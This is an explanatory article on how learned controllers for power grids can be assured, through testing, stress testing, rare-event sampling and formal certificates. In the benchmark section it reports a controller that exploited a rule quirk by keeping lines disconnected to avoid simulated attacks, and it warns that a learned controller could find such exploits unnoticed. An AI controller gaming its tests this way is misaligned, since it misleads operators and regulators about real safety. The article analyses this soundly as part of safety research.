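# Quantitative guarantees and test-based assurance for AI controllers in power grids and other critical infrastructure

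## Learned controllers and the limits a power grid must keep

A power grid needs constant adjustment to stay within its physical limits. Generators change their output, transformers change their voltage ratio, and operators open and close lines. Most automatic adjustments follow rules that engineers wrote. A learned controller, usually a neural network, instead gets its behaviour from training on data or simulation. Before it is connected to a grid, somebody has to show that it will act safely. Test-based assurance relies on how the controller behaved in a finite set of simulations, trials or hours of service. A quantitative guarantee is a numerical claim, such as a largest possible voltage error or a highest failure probability, that follows from stated assumptions. Engineers and researchers disagree about which of these a grid needs, for which tasks, and how far either can be trusted in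 conditions nobody foresaw.

### What the grid has to hold, and how fast

Frequency is the same throughout an interconnected power grid. Alternating current runs at 50 cycles a second (hertz) in Europe and 60 in North America, and it stays at that frequency only while generation matches consumption. When consumption exceeds generation, the rotating generators slow down and the frequency falls. In continental Europe, a drop of only 2%, to 49 hertz, triggers the automatic disconnection of customers.

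Voltage is more local. Engineers usually express it per unit (pu), as a fraction of its nominal value, and a typical permitted band runs from 0.95 to 1.05 pu. Low voltage can stall motors and lead to voltage collapse. High voltage damages equipment and can make generators disconnect, as happened in the Iberian blackout of April 2025.

Each power line has a rated maximum load because current heats the conductor and makes it sag. If an overloaded line trips, its power shifts immediately to neighbouring lines, which may then overload too.

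Suppose a short circuit knocks out a large power station. Protection relays, devices that open a circuit breaker when a measurement crosses a preset value, detect the fault within tens of milliseconds. Over the next seconds, voltage regulators hold the local voltage, and governors on the remaining generators raise output in proportion to the fall in frequency. The extra output stops the fall but leaves the frequency too low. Slower reserves then restore it. Swissgrid (2025), the Swiss transmission operator, gives an activation time of 5 minutes for secondary control energy and 12.5 minutes for the fast form of tertiary control energy. Dispatch, which sets each generator's output, follows over minutes to hours. Operators often decide how to switch lines and substations the evening before, but in an emergency they sometimes decide within minutes.

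Relays act too quickly for a person to approve each action, so engineers decided long ago that this layer must be automatic. Data centres are now adding load that can change within tens of milliseconds, according to an AZoM account of work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, where researchers are testing AI tools to inform operators. Requiring human approval is workable for tomorrow's switching plan, but not for control actions at that speed.

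Operators also have to prepare for losses that have not happened yet. The N-1 rule requires that the grid stay within limits after the loss of any single major component, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. For example, two parallel lines rated at 500 megawatts each might together deliver 600 megawatts to a city. Each runs at 60% of its rating, but if one trips, the other has to carry all 600 megawatts, 20% more than its rating. The rule therefore limits the pair to 500 megawatts, half their combined rating.

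A computer can check this by simulating each loss in turn. For one state of demand and generation, a grid with 1,000 components requires 1,000 calculations. Checking every pair of losses would require 499,500, and operators normally study only selected pairs. Some also keep a remedy ready for the minutes after a loss, so that they can run lines closer to their limits beforehand. *Real-time calculation and visualization of corrective actions*, a paper from a Nordic project, describes a tool that finds such remedies by optimisation, with mathematical guarantees that depend on its model of the system. Grid engineering therefore already has guarantees of this sort, but extending them to neural networks is difficult.

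The other important calculation, optimal power flow, finds the cheapest generator settings that keep the grid within its limits. Its inputs are the demand at each point of the grid, the cost of each generator, and the limits on voltages, lines and generators. Any solution must also satisfy the equations that describe how power divides among the lines. The line from the cheapest plant is often already full, so the solution usually includes some more expensive generation elsewhere. The exact equations are nonlinear and slow to solve on a large grid, and enforcing the N-1 rule means satisfying the limits for every listed loss at once. This is one reason for the interest in neural networks. After training on many solved cases, a network can produce near-optimal settings in a fraction of a second, though ordinary training does not force those settings to stay strictly within the limits.

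### How a learned controller differs from a written rule

A written rule might say "if the voltage at this transformer stays below 0.97 pu for 30 seconds, raise the tap by one step." An engineer can read it, list its branches and argue about each. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) describes today's automatic grid systems as pre-programmed responses of this kind, which sound an alarm when a temperature passes a threshold or start backup power when voltage drops. A neural network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights, few of which mean anything alone, so an engineer has no such list to review. Written rules also fail, sometimes badly, but a reviewer can at least see which situations they cover.

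Training takes two main forms. In supervised learning, engineers collect good answers, for instance thousands of solved optimal power flow cases, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to them. Reinforcement learning needs no model answers. The network receives the state of a simulated grid (line loadings, voltages, generator outputs) and returns an action, such as moving 20 megawatts from one generator to another. The simulator computes the next state and a score, the reward. Over many simulated days the algorithm shifts the weights so as to raise the expected total

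E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number slightly below 1, gives later rewards a little less weight.

That total is an average, which causes much of the safety problem. Suppose a controller earns 1 point on an ordinary simulated day and loses 1,000 points in a dangerous coincidence that occurs on one day in 100,000. The coincidence lowers the average by only 0.01 points. Training would favor a change to the weights that made ordinary days 2% better and left the coincidence just as harmful. If the coincidence never occurs in the simulation, it doesn't affect the weights.

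Much of the research uses Grid2Op, a simulation platform from the French transmission operator RTE. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark designed with grid operators, builds on Grid2Op and adds operating heuristics and safety constraints drawn from the operators' experience. The paper reports that existing methods struggle with uncertainty, goals many steps ahead, and hard physical limits.

A simulator also never matches the real plant exactly. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) compared a learned controller with a rule-based one on an industrial site's energy supply. Over 90 simulated days, the learned controller was cheaper, at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour against 8.8, and slightly better on security of supply, with a deviation of 0.9 kelvin against 1.1. On the real system, it was more expensive, at 8.6 cents against 8.3, and its deviation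 rose to 3.5 kelvin while the rule-based controller's stayed at 1.1. The real trial lasted only three days, so the small difference in cost may mean little. The increase in deviation is harder to attribute to chance, and it occurred even though the simulation model had been calibrated.

### Where learned systems stand in late 2026

Forecasting is the most established use of machine learning in power grids. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, covers machine learning for forecasts and decision support. In China, a company that runs a 10-gigawatt hydro, wind and solar base in Sichuan launched an AI platform in July 2026. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) quotes a company manager as saying that forecasting river inflow and planning operation now takes about 10 minutes instead of one to two hours, and that accuracy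 has risen by around 5 percent. A bad forecast can do harm, but it affects the grid through a dispatch calculation, and operators hold reserves against forecast error.

Tools that advise operators are the most active area. TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, has a tool that proposes how to rearrange substations to relieve overloaded lines, which Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe in *GridOptions Tool*. It covers a part of the 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations and runs the evening before the day being planned. It screens the permitted arrangements with a fast approximate calculation and narrows them to some 20 to 30 schedules. The commercial simulator that TenneT uses in operation then recomputes those schedules in full, including the N-1 cases, and the operator picks one. The tool's core is search and optimisation, with no trained controller, but it is often called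 AI, so counts of AI deployments may include tools that have no learned controller. NESO, the British system operator, found switching-optimisation tools partly developed and in operation for control-room support at 13 transmission operators, but still judged the technology to be at an early stage.

Other advisory systems do use trained models, and their developers have a person check the output before it is acted on. In Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing, a dispatch agent has been on trial since February 2026. A dispatcher interviewed by 李 (2026) in *雄安有个“电力智能管家”* says that every instruction must pass a safety check and be confirmed by a person, and that the system logs each step. Siemens Energy leads an American project to rank switching options for operators, who would review each one before acting. Nearly all the awards in the federal programme behind the project are for first-phase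 work, according to the trade magazine POWER. For PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, lists outage planning, forecasting and operator training among the uses of AI, but rules out "autonomous operation of the grid".

Direct control is rare. The clearest case is Swissgrid's Optimizer Autopilot, which went into service between January and May 2025. It predicts the imbalance between generation and consumption, selects the cheapest suitable offers of control energy, and activates them without waiting for approval, while operators watch the results. Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, reports that control-room staff hardly used an earlier advisory version, partly because it took too much of their time, and that interns had to help keep it in use until the automatic version arrived.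 The Autopilot forms a closed loop with the grid, since each acts on the other over time, but its role is narrow. It chooses only among market offers, on a scale of minutes, and conventional governors still handle the first seconds. Steiner does not separate what a trained model decides from what ordinary optimisation decides, so the case may be weaker evidence about learned control than it looks.

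A second candidate is Shenzhen's dispatch model, which filters 20,000 to 30,000 alarms a day on the distribution grid and checks switching orders. This year it joined the process that automatically restores 10-kilovolt equipment after a fault. 科技日报's *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (2026), a newspaper report on the model's first year, gives an average time of 1.5 minutes for a successful automatic restoration. It is unclear how much the model contributes to that result, since automatic restoration schemes also exist without AI.

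Beyond these, there are few published examples of learned controllers acting directly on a public grid, and there is no full count. On 17 September 2026, New York's utility regulator ordered companies to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Most research on learned switching is still done in simulation. The 2025 survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* describes the gap between Grid2Op's test cases and real grids as a significant open challenge.

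Recent benchmark results leave some doubt about what learning adds to grid control. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) presents a controller that completed 189 of 208 episodes in the final, hidden test of a recent benchmark. The controller simulates candidate actions and compares the outcomes to choose one. Earlier versions tried learned components to propose, rank or directly select actions. The paper reasonably limits its conclusions to the models it tried. The controller lost the other 19 episodes, about 9%, which is far more than an operator could accept in service.

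### Three kinds of claim

Much of the disagreement comes from treating different claims about safety as if they were stronger and weaker versions of one claim.

*Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) describes learned controllers that went through 50,000 simulated steps without a failed power-flow calculation or a state in which small oscillations would grow instead of dying out. This is a record of what happened in those tests, and anyone with the code and data could check it. But steps in the same episode resemble one another, so the record contains far fewer than 50,000 separate pieces of evidence. By itself, it implies nothing about the next step.

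The claim that a controller "fails with probability below p, with this confidence" is an inference from a sample to a wider population of cases. Here p is the ceiling on the failure rate, and the confidence describes the method used to calculate it. At 95% confidence, the method would give a ceiling that is too low in at most 5% of repetitions. The inference also requires the test cases to resemble a random draw from the conditions the controller will face in service. Dalrymple mentions a target of this type from nuclear power, which is a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of dangerous failure per year. If 1,000 devices were each exactly at that ceiling, there would be one dangerous failure among them every ten years on average.

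The claim "It cannot exceed this bound in this operating domain" applies to every case in the domain, so it does not rest on sampling. The operating domain, D, is the stated set of inputs, grid states and disturbances that the claim covers. If v(x) is the voltage that results in case x, the claim might be that |v(x) − 1| ≤ 0.05 pu for every x in D, including cases that nobody has simulated. The guarantee depends on D and on the grid model used to compute v. If D allows demand up to 120% of forecast, the bound does not apply on a day when demand reaches 125%. A computed bound can also be looser than the truth. A controller whose real worst error is 0.04 pu meets the 0.05 pu limit, but the analysis may only establish a bound of 0.07 pu, which is too loose to prove that the controller is safe.

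An example from Dalrymple shows how the claims differ. A transformer overheats in an unexpected heatwave just as cloud cuts renewable output, a combination the testers never tried. The test record therefore contains no information about it. A failure probability accounts for it only if the sampling could have produced it, and even then a low p does not rule out disaster in this case. A worst-case bound covers it fully if D includes both the heat and the cloud and the model describes the overheating transformer correctly, but otherwise gives no protection.

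### Four views on what to require

Advocates of more rigorous testing argue that simulation, field trials and long operating records can justify using a learned controller, as they have for other grid equipment. Advocates of proof, including Dalrymple, who directs the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, want a certificate showing before deployment that the controller meets its specification in a model of the grid, and they want a separate program to be able to check that certificate. Others would let an unproven controller propose actions and have a safety filter check each one as the system runs. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes such a filter, which blocked about ten actions per 200-step run on a large simulated grid. Many operators, including PJM, would use learned systems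 to inform decisions but leave the final ones to people and conventional controls.

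## The case for relying on simulation, field trials and operating records

A test can run the same compiled controller that will go into service, on the same processor, with measurements that arrive late and slightly rounded. A proof covers a mathematical description of these things, and somebody has to choose what the description leaves out. This is the main reason advocates of testing trust tests more than proofs.

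In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe simulation tests of ACAS X, an aircraft system that detects an impending mid-air collision and tells the pilots to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing the system, and the researchers received prototypes as compiled files whose internal state they could not see. They connected these files directly to a simulator of aircraft, sensors and pilots. Formal verification, which proves that a property holds in every case a model allows, would have covered more cases, but Lee and colleagues point out that it scales poorly to large systems, so its users often simplify the model or verify only part of the system. DNV, which certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes a similar problem in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. Engineers often use a simplified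 model to calculate a safe operating region, and the real system may still fail in parts of that region.

Another argument is that power grids already rely on simulation and testing. Operators run national grids using the N-1 check, which is a finite list of simulated losses. Before a new relay goes into service, engineers inject currents that imitate a fault and time how quickly the breaker opens. They also change a generator's voltage setting in small steps and record how the generator responds. Few conventional controls have come with a proof covering every state of the grid. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, takes the large volume of safety-critical software already in use as evidence that ordinary development methods work, though those methods give no failure rate.

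The precedent is weaker for neural networks. An engineer can predict what a governor will do between two tested frequencies, but a network's output between two tested points may be unlike its output at either. Advocates of testing propose to compensate with many more tests. Ashmore, who works at a British defence laboratory, ran 320 test cases a second on each processor core for a control algorithm already in service. At that rate, a 32-core machine could try every combination of three 8-bit integers and three on-off flags, about 134 million inputs, in under four hours. A controller that reads a thousand grid measurements has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers have to choose which ones to try.

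### From simulated days to the live grid

A serious test campaign starts with simulation, where failures do no damage. Replaying historical days gives realistic combinations of weather, demand and outages, but ten years of records contain only about 3,650 days. Many of them are alike, and all come from a grid that had less solar power and fewer data centres than the one the controller will run. Engineers therefore add synthetic days from a statistical model fitted to the records. They can generate thousands of years of synthetic data and include hotter summers or more wind power. They should also keep some days hidden from the developers, who would otherwise tune the controller to the test.

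The next stage is hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which engineers connect the real control device to a computer that simulates the grid in real time. The computer sends the device the signals it would receive in a substation, and the device's commands go back into the simulation. This can expose faults in timing and communication that an all-software simulation misses. For example, a controller may be trying to damp a power swing that repeats once a second between two regions. If its measurements arrive half a second late, it will act in the wrong direction and the swing will grow. The drawback is that testing is slow, because simulating a week of operation takes a week. Twenty test rigs running all year would cover about 1,040 weeks of operation.

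In shadow running, the new controller receives live measurements from the grid and calculates actions, but only the existing control acts on the grid. Engineers compare the two sets of actions and look closely at where they differ. This tests the new controller on real sensor faults and real weather at almost no risk. However, it doesn't test the closed loop, because the grid responds only to the existing control. If the new controller would slowly push the grid into an unfamiliar state, engineers won't see how it would act there.

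Only a live trial tests that. In a staged release, the operator might first let the controller adjust one transformer, or change one generator's output by at most 5 megawatts, on weekdays when specialists are present. Criteria written beforehand set when the controller gets more authority and when the operator must roll back to the old control. The old control keeps tracking the state of the grid during the trial so that it can take over without a jump in output. Rollback limits how long a bad controller acts, but it cannot reverse a cascade of line trips that is over within seconds.

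The industrial energy controller described earlier had a problem that appeared only on the real plant, which is a reason to go through all the stages. Most published work on learned control of transmission grids has not done so. AI4REALNET, a European research project whose members include RTE and TenneT, has a test protocol with 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. As of February 2026, the project planned to integrate its components on a virtual machine at RTE in April (AI4REALNET, 2026).

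### What the grid benchmarks measure

The best-known tests of grid controllers are the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, which began in 2019 and use RTE's Grid2Op simulator. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 edition. Each controller, which the competitors call an agent, ran a simulated grid for a week in 2,016 five-minute steps. It could change the output of generators, connect or disconnect lines, and rearrange substations. Each simulated substation has two busbars, the conductors to which lines, generators and loads connect. Moving a line from one busbar to the other redirects power.

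The number of arrangements grows very quickly. *RL2Grid* counts 55 possible actions at a substation with four lines, two generators and one load, and more than 65,000 at some substations in larger grids. The 2020 agents could choose from over 70,000 discrete actions and adjust 40 quantities. In one of the two tracks, a simulated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. The other track changed the share of renewable energy to levels the agents had not seen in training.

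The episode ended early if any customer lost power. An immediate blackout scored −100, matching the result of doing nothing scored 0, and completing the week scored 80. Agents could earn up to 20 more by cutting operating costs. The organisers averaged the scores over 24 hidden weeks, and the winner reached 59.26 in the track with the opponent and 51.06 in the other. These averages don't show how many weeks ended in a blackout, which an operator would want to know first. The top ten teams in each track all used the simulator to test actions before taking them. One of the top five agents was purely rule-based, according to *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024).

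The 2026 edition uses a grid with 186 lines, 62 generators and 118 buses, which are the points where equipment connects. Operating cost makes up 80% of the score, and the use of available renewable energy makes up the other 20%. The controller that completed 189 of 208 hidden weeks scored 64.39. Its developers had first tried 14 variants on a separate set of 208 weeks. The version they submitted completed fewer of those weeks (184) but scored 72.93, and they have not found the cause of the difference. On the 764 weeks that the developers ran on their own machines, their controller completed 706 and a controller that did nothing completed 152.

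Part of that success came from a quirk in the rules. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* explains that the simulated attacker cancels an attack on a region if any of the region's target lines is already out of service. The controller therefore kept one such line disconnected in each of the three regions whenever loading allowed. With this trick, it faced 62 attacks over the 764 weeks. Without it, the controller faced 2,378 attacks and completed 27 fewer weeks. On a real grid, disconnecting a line would not prevent a storm and would leave less spare capacity to withstand it. The paper discloses the trick, which was easy to spot because engineers wrote it. A learned controller could find a similar one during training without anybody noticing.

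*RL2Grid* uses longer episodes, of a month each, and measures the fraction of the month that the grid stays in operation. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, by Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, gives the weights in RL2Grid's reward as 1 for survival, 0.5 for spare line capacity and 0.5 for cost. On a 14-bus grid, the best standard learning algorithm kept the grid running for 99% of the month when the developers added a rule to do nothing while every line was below 95% of its limit. On the 36-bus and 118-bus grids they tested, no algorithm exceeded 29%, or about nine days. When the developers built operating limits into the training of one algorithm on the 14-bus grid, it performed poorly and broke the limits more severely than the unconstrained versions.

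More recent learned agents do better than the standard algorithms on large grids, but not well enough to be put into service. In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), the best agent survived 357 steps on a 118-bus grid, compared with 92 for a standard algorithm, and had a voltage violation rate of 1.7%. Small test grids are close to solved, but on large ones the best results in these papers come from the 2026 competition controller, which has no learned decision rule.

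### Searching for failures on purpose

When a controller rarely fails, testing it on random days is an inefficient way to find out how it fails, because it passes on nearly all of them. Lee and colleagues' adaptive stress testing instead trains a second learning algorithm to cause failures. At each step, this algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another aircraft. It receives a reward for causing a failure, and a larger one if the disturbances were probable.

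The second part matters because almost any system fails under a sufficiently absurd sequence of events. Let f(xₜ | sₜ) be the probability density of disturbance xₜ when the simulation is in state sₜ. If the disturbances are independent over time, the density of a whole sequence is the product of these terms, and the adversary looks for a sequence that ends in failure and maximises

log f(x₀ | s₀) + log f(x₁ | s₁) + log f(x₂ | s₂) + …

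The logarithm turns the product into a sum, the form that reinforcement learning maximises. When a sequence ends without a failure, the closest distance between the aircraft measures how near the adversary came to causing one. For a grid controller, the disturbances might be line outages, forecast errors and faulty measurements, and the remaining margin on the most heavily loaded line could replace the distance.

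Lee and colleagues searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft using the ACAS X collision avoidance system and found near-collisions in 18. They chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble, and most of the sequences would be very rare in real flight, so this is not a failure rate. With three aircraft, they found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, each aircraft received conflicting coordination messages from the other two, and ACAS X told all three to follow the same vertical rate. The ACAS X developers already knew of this fault and were working on it. The team also ran 2,700 encounters with both ACAS X and its predecessor, and found ten starting situations from which only ACAS X led to a near-collision. An operator replacing a conventional voltage controller with a learned one could use the same comparison to find conditions in which the learned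 controller is worse.

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) tests learned agents on a simulated power grid, using three adversaries that alter the measurements an agent receives but not the grid itself. The first imitates ordinary faults by setting a measurement to zero or distorting it, for half an hour on average. The second shifts measurements by up to 10%, a limit chosen because earlier work had found that the grid's own error checks can miss changes of that size. The third learns when an attack does the most harm. The tests record how often the agent changes its decision, how much reward it loses, and how long the grid survives. They are meant to help developers show that they meet the European Union's AI Act, which requires robustness in high-risk systems but gives no detailed method for measuring it.

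Developers can also use the failures to improve the controller. Marzari and colleagues saved the states in which an agent had acted unsafely and restarted part of its training from them. On a grid with six substations, the retrained agents broke limits less often and earned more reward. After such retraining, the testers need to search again, because fixing the known failures may have created others. A search that finds no failures is hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that when theirs found none, they could not tell whether no failure was possible or the algorithm had missed one.

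### Estimating a one-in-a-million failure

Testers who find a failure still don't know how often it will happen in service. The simplest way to estimate that is to draw test cases at random from the conditions expected in service and count the failures. If the true probability of failure is μ per run, n runs produce about nμ failures, with a standard deviation of about √(nμ). The relative error is about 1/√(nμ), so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures. For a controller that fails once in a million runs, that means about 100 million runs, and about a third of such campaigns would still be off by more than 10%.

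The computing time needed depends on what counts as a run. The rollout controller used 17,384 seconds for 208 simulated weeks, or about 84 seconds a week. At that speed, 100 million weeks would take 265 years on one machine, or a little over three months on 1,000 machines.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous cases more common in the test than in service, and then correcting for it. Let f be the probability density of conditions in service and g the density that the testers choose, known as the proposal distribution. Each failure at condition x counts with a weight of f(x)/g(x). If a condition is 100,000 times as common in the test as in service, a failure there counts as one hundred-thousandth of a failure. The estimate is

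μ ≈ (1/n) × the sum of f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ) over all runs i that failed.

This is correct on average because the test produces condition x with density g(x), so multiplying by f(x)/g(x) cancels g(x) and leaves f(x). The cancellation works only if g(x) is above zero wherever the controller can fail.

For example, let x be the error in a demand forecast, measured in standard deviations and following a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Suppose the controller lets a line overload whenever x is above 4.75, which has a probability of about one in a million. The testers shift the centre of the bell curve to 4.75. About half of their runs now fail, and a failure at x = 5 has a weight of roughly 0.0000038. Reaching a relative error of 10% then takes about 540 runs instead of 100 million.

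Suppose the controller also fails when demand is so far below the forecast that the voltage rises too high, which happens whenever x is below −4.26. This second kind of failure has a probability of about one in 100,000, so the true total is about 11 in a million. The shifted curve is centred nine standard deviations away from this second region, so a test run would land there about once in 10¹⁹ tries. The 540 runs would still give an estimate of about one in a million, with an apparent error of 10%. Another 10,000 runs would reduce the apparent error but leave the estimate 11 times too low.

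Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove a general version of this result. When the proposal distribution misses a failure region, the estimate can be far too low while the usual measure of its precision looks acceptable. They train a classifier to overestimate the set of failures, so that its mistakes raise the estimate. This method gives a guarantee only if the failure set has a certain shape, roughly that a dangerous case stays dangerous when inputs increase. The demand example does not meet this condition, because raising demand from a very low level to a normal one removes the danger.

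DNV recommends a simpler precaution called a defensive mixture, in which testers draw some cases from the risky region and the rest from normal operation. In tests on a car's cruise control and a small drone, the method gave tighter limits on the failure probability than plain sampling. The normal cases also keep the weights from becoming very large, but they reveal an unsuspected type of failure no faster than plain sampling. If a tenth of the runs come from normal operation, the high-voltage failure in the example turns up about once in a million runs. Importance sampling saves the most work when engineers already know roughly where the failures are.

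### Conditions nobody simulated

Careful advocates of testing attach conditions to their figures. DNV's figures apply only if the simulator is close enough to the real system and the testers have assumed the right distribution of operating conditions. Ashmore adds that the test hardware has to match the hardware in service, and that testing against written requirements doesn't reveal errors in the requirements themselves. Ashmore still considers a rough figure useful, because an estimate within a factor of ten can help engineers decide which part of a system to strengthen.

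The assumed distribution is the hardest of these conditions to check for rare events. A generator of synthetic days that treats heat and cloud as independent may produce the combination in Dalrymple's example far too rarely. If the generator cannot produce it at all, f is zero there, and the estimate will omit it whatever g is used. Grid benchmarks also have gaps. *RL2Grid* notes that its data are synthetic, that real grids can have thousands of buses, and that random outages are no substitute for checking the loss of every component.

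An operating record is valuable because the real grid produces combinations of conditions that nobody thought to simulate. Operators can add each one to the test set after it occurs. The record builds up slowly, though, and covers only one version of the controller. Retraining changes the weights, so years of good service by the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

Advocates of testing therefore concede that some dangerous conditions will first appear in service. They can reply that proof has a similar gap, because it covers only the operating domain that people have specified. They also rely on safeguards other than tests. *Can AI Transform the Power Sector*, from Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, lists unforeseen situations among the possible causes of catastrophic failure and calls for continuous monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms as well as rigorous testing.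 A staged release keeps the damage from a first occurrence small while the controller's authority is limited, but a first occurrence could cause a blackout once the controller runs a whole region.

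## The case for proof against a model and a specification

In the June 2025 essay on blackouts, Dalrymple argues that "probably safe" is not good enough for a power grid and gives three objections to testing.

The first is that tests cover only a tiny fraction of possible situations. With only 20 conditions at 10 levels each, a computer simulating a billion combinations per second would take more than 3,000 years to try them all. Small samples can still be informative, since pollsters learn a good deal about millions of voters from a few thousand. Low coverage matters most when a failure requires a rare combination of conditions, and many large blackouts start with one.

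Dalrymple also objects that engineers tend to fix the failures they find with ad hoc patches. If a controller wrongly shuts down a power station when demand is high, they may add a rule that forbids shutdowns above a certain demand. That rule could later block an emergency shutdown when equipment has failed. People can write the same mistake into a formal specification, but if the specification also requires emergency shutdowns, a proof attempt will reveal the conflict before anyone installs the controller.

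The essay's last objection, that testing cannot give quantitative guarantees, is worded too strongly, since random sampling can produce a failure probability. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) are more careful in a longer paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They accept that a million miles of driving without an intervention is evidence of a driverless car's low failure rate. Their main objection is that every such figure assumes that operating conditions will resemble test conditions. They note that the car's figure may stop applying if other drivers become more aggressive around driverless cars. A grid controller's figure could likewise stop applying if households change when they charge their batteries.

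### Model, specification and verifier

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", a position paper by 17 authors including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes a research programme as an alternative to test-based assurance. It reports no experiments. A system counts as guaranteed safe AI if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from a model, a specification and a verifier.

The model describes how the AI system's actions affect the world. It has to include every effect that matters to the specification, and where the truth is uncertain, it should allow too many possibilities rather than too few. For example, a grid model might let demand take any value within a range instead of predicting it. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same treatment for human behaviour. The proof has to hold for every behaviour the model permits.

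The specification defines which effects are acceptable. It is relatively easy to write for a power grid, because limits on voltage, frequency and line loading are already numerical. A chatbot developer who wants to rule out "harmful" advice has no agreed formula for it. The paper ranks specifications from 0 to 7. Hand-written rules for a few limited properties, such as a voltage floor, are at level 3, and level 7 would encode everything people want in every context.

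The verifier takes the AI system, the model and the specification, and returns the guarantee. Ideally, this is a certificate proving that the specification holds in every case the model allows. It may also be an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The weakest guarantee that meets the definition is an estimate that would become exact with unlimited computing time, but its error is unknown when the computation stops.

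The paper rates verifiers on a separate scale from 0 to 10. Levels 1 to 3 are forms of ordinary testing, from improvised trials to randomised scenarios. At level 4, a program searches for failures from the outside, and at level 5 it also has access to the system's internal states. The search that Lee and colleagues ran on the ACAS X collision avoidance system would probably count as level 4. Verifiers at levels 6 and 7 would cover every possible input if they ran forever. From level 8, the verifier can also calculate how much it has left uncovered after a finite run, and the paper counts only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. At level 9, the true probability of failure cannot exceed the stated figure, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for a person to read and check.

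A high level on this scale provides little assurance if the model is poor. Models therefore have their own ranking, with trained black-box simulators near the bottom and models derived soundly from the laws of physics near the top. Some critics think the world is too complicated to model adequately. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method rests on beliefs about the world, and that building a model at least puts those beliefs in writing, where a regulator can challenge them. They also want testing to continue, as the cheaper part of a portfolio of methods.

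### A voltage floor, from words to certificate

One requirement in Dalrymple's essay is that the voltage should never drop below a set level. For example, a learned controller might decide how much power a battery supplies in a small town at the end of a single power line.

Engineers first have to make the words precise. A short circuit pulls the voltage down for a fraction of a second whatever the controller does, so they cannot take "never" literally. They might require at least 0.95 pu at the town's substation once the voltage has settled after each change in the battery's output. (Voltage that is still moving needs other tools, such as Lyapunov functions, which can show that a disturbance dies out.)

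They also need a model. Suppose the voltage falls by 0.01 pu for each megawatt that the line carries into the town:

v = 1.02 − 0.01 × (d − u),

where d is the town's demand and u is the battery's output, both in megawatts. The operating domain is any demand from 0 to 12 megawatts. At 12 megawatts with no help from the battery, the voltage would be 0.90 pu, so safety depends on the controller. If π(d) is the output that the controller chooses at demand d, the specification becomes

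1.02 − 0.01 × (d − π(d)) ≥ 0.95 for every d from 0 to 12.

There are infinitely many values of d, so the verifier cannot try them all. It splits the range into intervals and uses the network's weights to calculate the least output the controller could choose anywhere in each one. The certificate might be this table:

| Demand (MW) | Least possible battery output (MW) | Lowest possible voltage (pu) |
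|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 0 | 0.960 |
| 6 to 10 | 3.5 | 0.955 |
| 10 to 12 | 5.5 | 0.955 |

The last column is pessimistic because it combines the highest demand in each row with the lowest output. If the lowest output in the second row were 1 megawatt, the row would give 0.93 pu and the proof would fail. The controller might still be safe, since it could supply 1 megawatt only when demand is 6 and far more when demand is 10. The verifier would then split the row into narrower intervals and try again. Real networks have many inputs, so the number of intervals can grow very quickly.

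A separate program then checks the certificate by recalculating each row and confirming that the rows cover the whole range. The check does not depend on how anyone trained the network or chose the intervals. Dalrymple and colleagues say that checking a formal proof is easier than finding one, and that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking. Engineers have to trust the checker, the model and the specification, but not an AI system that wrote the proof.

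Once the controller is in service, a monitor checks the assumptions, which in this example are that demand is no higher than 12 megawatts and that the battery has enough charge. It also compares the measured voltage with the model's prediction. When demand is 11 megawatts and the battery supplies 6, the model predicts 0.97 pu. If the meter reads 0.955, the town's voltage is still above the floor, but the model is wrong, perhaps because an outage elsewhere has lowered the voltage at the start of the line. The monitor can then switch to a conventional controller before the voltage becomes dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues want this backup to be trustworthy too, because simply switching off a controller while it is operating may be unsafe.

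The certificate proves only the properties that the engineers specified. A controller that always ran the battery at 8 megawatts would meet this specification but push the voltage to 1.10 pu whenever demand fell to zero.

### Where a figure like 1 in 10,000 comes from

The essay presents nuclear power and aviation as precedents, but proofs alone cannot show that a nuclear plant meets the target failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per year. Engineers usually estimate that rate using a risk model and data on how often components fail.

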